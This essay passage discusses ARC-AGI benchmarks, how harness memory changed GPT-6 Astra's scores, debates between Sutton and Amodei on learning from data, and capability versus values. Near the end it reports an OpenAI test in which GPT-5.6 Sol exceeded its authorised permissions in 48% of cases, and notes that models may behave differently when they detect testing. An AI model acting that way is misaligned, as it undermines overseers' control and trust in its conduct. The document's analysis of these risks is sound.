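ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. When o3 appeared, early results suggested it might score under 30% on the new version even at high compute, while a smart person could still score over 95% without training, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark*.

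The 2025 competition limited how much compute each entry could use. The winner among 1,455 teams scored 24.03%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The leading entries relied on what *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls refinement loops, in which a program proposes an answer, checks it against the example pairs, and uses the errors to propose a better one.

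Commercial models had no such limit. In February 2026 Google announced that Gemini 3 Deep Think, which spends a long time on each problem, had scored 84.6% on the second version. That version was therefore an obstacle for about a year, compared with more than four years for the first.

ARC Prize (2025) says that reasoning systems are as important as the invention of language models, and that AGI still needs new ideas. Amodei would probably accept the first claim, but say that RL was already on his list as a scalable objective.

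### Games without instructions

ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. This version replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player gets no instructions, so it has to press buttons, see what changes, infer the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with how many people need, so trying everything until something works gets a low score. Every leading model scored below 1% at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model, had reached 7.8%.

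OpenAI thought this was oddly low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, so its engineers looked at the games Sol had played. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two faults in the harness, the software that passes information between a game and a model. The harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

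The engineers changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again at every move. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

GPT-6 Astra gave a more dramatic example in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses on the same hidden games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long conversations, much as OpenAI's July version did.

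| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter, with the same parameters and training. The difference comes entirely from how the model ran, and mostly from what it could remember. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter's best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

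The dip at low effort in the Standard harness may occur because the harness keeps the model's notes but deletes its private reasoning. A model with no private reasoning has to put all its thinking into its notes. At low effort, it may move some of that thinking into private reasoning and so lose it.

However, good software can't replace a good model. Sol had similar help in July and still reached only 38.3%, though on the public games. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the effect of a better model with the effect of better memory. Under similar conditions, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

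Chollet objects to special software because ordinary people can play these games without help, and he thinks a true AGI should too. This is a good objection to a harness that contains hints about the games, but a weaker one to a harness that only lets a model keep its own reasoning between moves, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would play badly too. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the adapter score seems closer to what Astra can do.

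### What outsiders can't conclude from Astra

The 99.9% result does not prove that the list is sufficient once a developer adds answer compute and memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says only that the model combines years of research with major investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to act as people intend). It gives no amounts, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Astra is a larger version of Sol, has a new architecture, or learned by some method that no version of the list covers.

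Outsiders also don't know what OpenAI trained Astra on. ARC Prize publishes 25 demonstration games, and a company could easily generate thousands more in the same style. A model trained on them would already have learned that buttons tend to move things and that levels have hidden goals. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the compute used at each stage of training and the scores of a copy trained without any games of this kind.

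ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it had said beforehand that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, while most work outside a laboratory has neither.

### Learning from less

With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, and on average about half as many. This was a surprise, because ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could complete the games. The human medians come from ARC Prize's tests of about 500 members of the public before the launch, and each counts only the people who finished that level.

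So Astra learns a new game from less experience than a person needs. But it had far more training before its first game than any person gets, and the objection from human learning is strongest on this point.

Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or more than 11 trillion words, which is roughly 50,000 times as many. The comparison leaves out everything people see and touch, which must help them learn. But people who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason from a tiny fraction of the words a model is trained on.

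Sutton objects to what language models learn, as well as to how much data they use. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that these models learn to imitate what people say, while intelligence means working out what to do. In his view, a language model predicts the next word a person would write but not what will happen in the world if it acts, so it can't learn by comparing such predictions with what happens.

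Sutton also denied that next-word prediction is a real goal, because predicting a word changes nothing in the world. An agent with a goal and a reward can learn from experience which actions were right, and it can keep learning for as long as it acts. Sutton thinks animals learn this way and that people share most of this ability with them. He said understanding a squirrel would get researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

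Amodei treats language models as a victory for general methods over human knowledge. Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, sees them as partly another way of building in human knowledge, because they depend on text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, since more compute can supply more experience but not more good text.

RL on language models addresses some of Sutton's criticism, because it gives the model a goal, and Astra's play doesn't look like imitation of human text. When ARC Prize let it write code in one of the maze games, Astra built a program that checked its predictions against what happened. That is close to the surprise Sutton said was missing. But what Astra learned stayed in its notes and programs. Its parameters didn't change, so without those files it would have to learn the same game again.

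### Amodei's replies

In 2026 Amodei conceded to Patel that the difference in data is "a genuine puzzle" and that he didn't have a full answer, though he still guessed that it wouldn't matter.

His first reply is that a person starts with a brain whose regions evolution has already connected to the right inputs and outputs, whereas a language model starts as random numbers. Pretraining therefore has to provide some of what people get from evolution as well as what they learn in a lifetime, and he places it somewhere between the two.

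This helps, but the size of the human genome limits how far the analogy can go. The genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit in 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. Kimi K2's parameters would take up more than a thousand times that space at one byte each. Evolution can't have stored a comparable library of facts in the genome. It could have stored a good initial wiring plan and a good way of learning, and Sutton says the models lack a better way of learning. If he is right, the evolution analogy identifies what the models are missing but doesn't show how to provide it.

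Amodei's second reply is about in-context learning, in which a model learns from the text it is given without any change to its parameters. A model that can take in a million tokens at once can learn a good deal from them. He compares this to learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term".

A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at an ordinary pace, which is enough for a thorough briefing. Patel's example was a video editor who spends six months learning what he and his audience like. At 30,000 words a day, six months comes to more than 7 million tokens, not counting video. Amodei said that making contexts longer is an engineering problem, which involves training on them and storing the extra data. Patel replied that context lengths had grown little in about two years, and that users reported worse results as contexts filled up.

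### Learning on the job

Amodei's best example is programming. He said users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rarely complain that it hasn't spent a year at their company. It reads the existing code and learns in minutes what might take a new employee months. Patel answered that programmers are unusual in writing down nearly everything a newcomer needs. That seems right, since a video editor, for example, keeps what they know about a client's taste mostly in their head.

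Even in programming, the early evidence was mixed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced developers working on code they knew well took about 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had sped them up. One possible reason is that the models lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of each project. When Patel raised the result, Amodei said the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but developers' impressions aren't reliable evidence either.

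OpenAI's experiment with Sol is better evidence about learning within one session, because the engineers changed only what the model could remember. With its past reasoning available, Sol got better as a game went on and kept to coherent strategies. ARC Prize describes PRO-LONG, a framework from a Duke University researcher that extends this kind of memory. It lets a model search the full history of its moves with code, so the history doesn't have to fit in the context.

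Astra used PRO-LONG to write tools as it needed them. In the maze game, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for fighting guards and another for moving patrols. An employee who builds up a collection of useful spreadsheets learns in a similar way. However, ARC Prize describes a new set of tools for each game, not one set that improved from game to game.

Changing the parameters after deployment is harder. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a small language model write its own training examples and then train on them. They used RL to reward it for writing examples that helped. The model solved 72.5% of a small selection of ARC puzzles this way, compared with 20% without the RL. But in another experiment, each new round of self-training made the model worse at what it had learned in earlier rounds, whereas people usually keep their old skills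 when they learn new ones.

Amodei said Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within one or two years. He also thinks AI companies could earn trillions of dollars without it, since a model that already knows more than any employee has less to learn. He may be right about the revenue, but that wouldn't show that the list is sufficient for everything people do, because a system can be extremely valuable and still lack an ability that every new employee has.

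A simple test would be to give a model 50 unfamiliar games in a row and let it keep any notes and tools. If it needs fewer actions on the last ten than a copy that hasn't played the first 40, it is learning something general from experience. Repeating the test over months of real work would show whether the gains last or get lost as its notes grow longer.

### Capability and values

Amodei's 2017 essay covers what an AI system will try to do as well as what it can do. According to Roose, Amodei wanted to set the right conditions and let models work out for themselves what was safe, instead of adding elaborate protocols.

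Six years later he told Patel that alignment and values are "not guaranteed to emerge with scale". He said pretraining is about "facts not values". The training text contains the words of both honest people and liars, and lowering the loss makes a model better at predicting both without training it to favor either.

These statements can be reconciled, although in the first, models find out what is safe on their own, and in the second, they don't acquire good values just by getting bigger. The snowflake grower has to set the temperature and humidity as well as supply the vapour. Similarly, on this view, scale supplies the ability, and the training target has to supply the values. This fits the alternatives to next-word prediction that Amodei mentioned, several of which he described as ways of both training and aligning models.

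A laboratory can tell whether its settings produce capability by measuring the model's loss on text it hasn't seen. It has no equally good way to measure values, because a model may behave well in a test and differently elsewhere, particularly if it can tell that it is being tested. This limits the advice to "get the conditions right", which is useful only if the laboratory can find out whether it has done so.

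This weakens the case against the protocols. Amodei's tweezers analogy is a fair criticism of trying to assemble good values piece by piece. It doesn't apply to the protocols, which leave the model's values alone and limit the damage if the training conditions were wrong. A laboratory can shape a model's values through training and also use the protocols, which it needs more when it is less able to measure those values. Amodei may have answered this in the pages that Roose withheld.

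Results from recent OpenAI models support his later statement. OpenAI tested whether a model would exceed its permissions when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI designed the test around one kind of incident, so Astra's result is weak evidence of how it behaves in other situations. Sol's result is harder to dismiss, because Sol was far more capable than GPT-5.5 and that alone wasn't enough to keep it within its limits.
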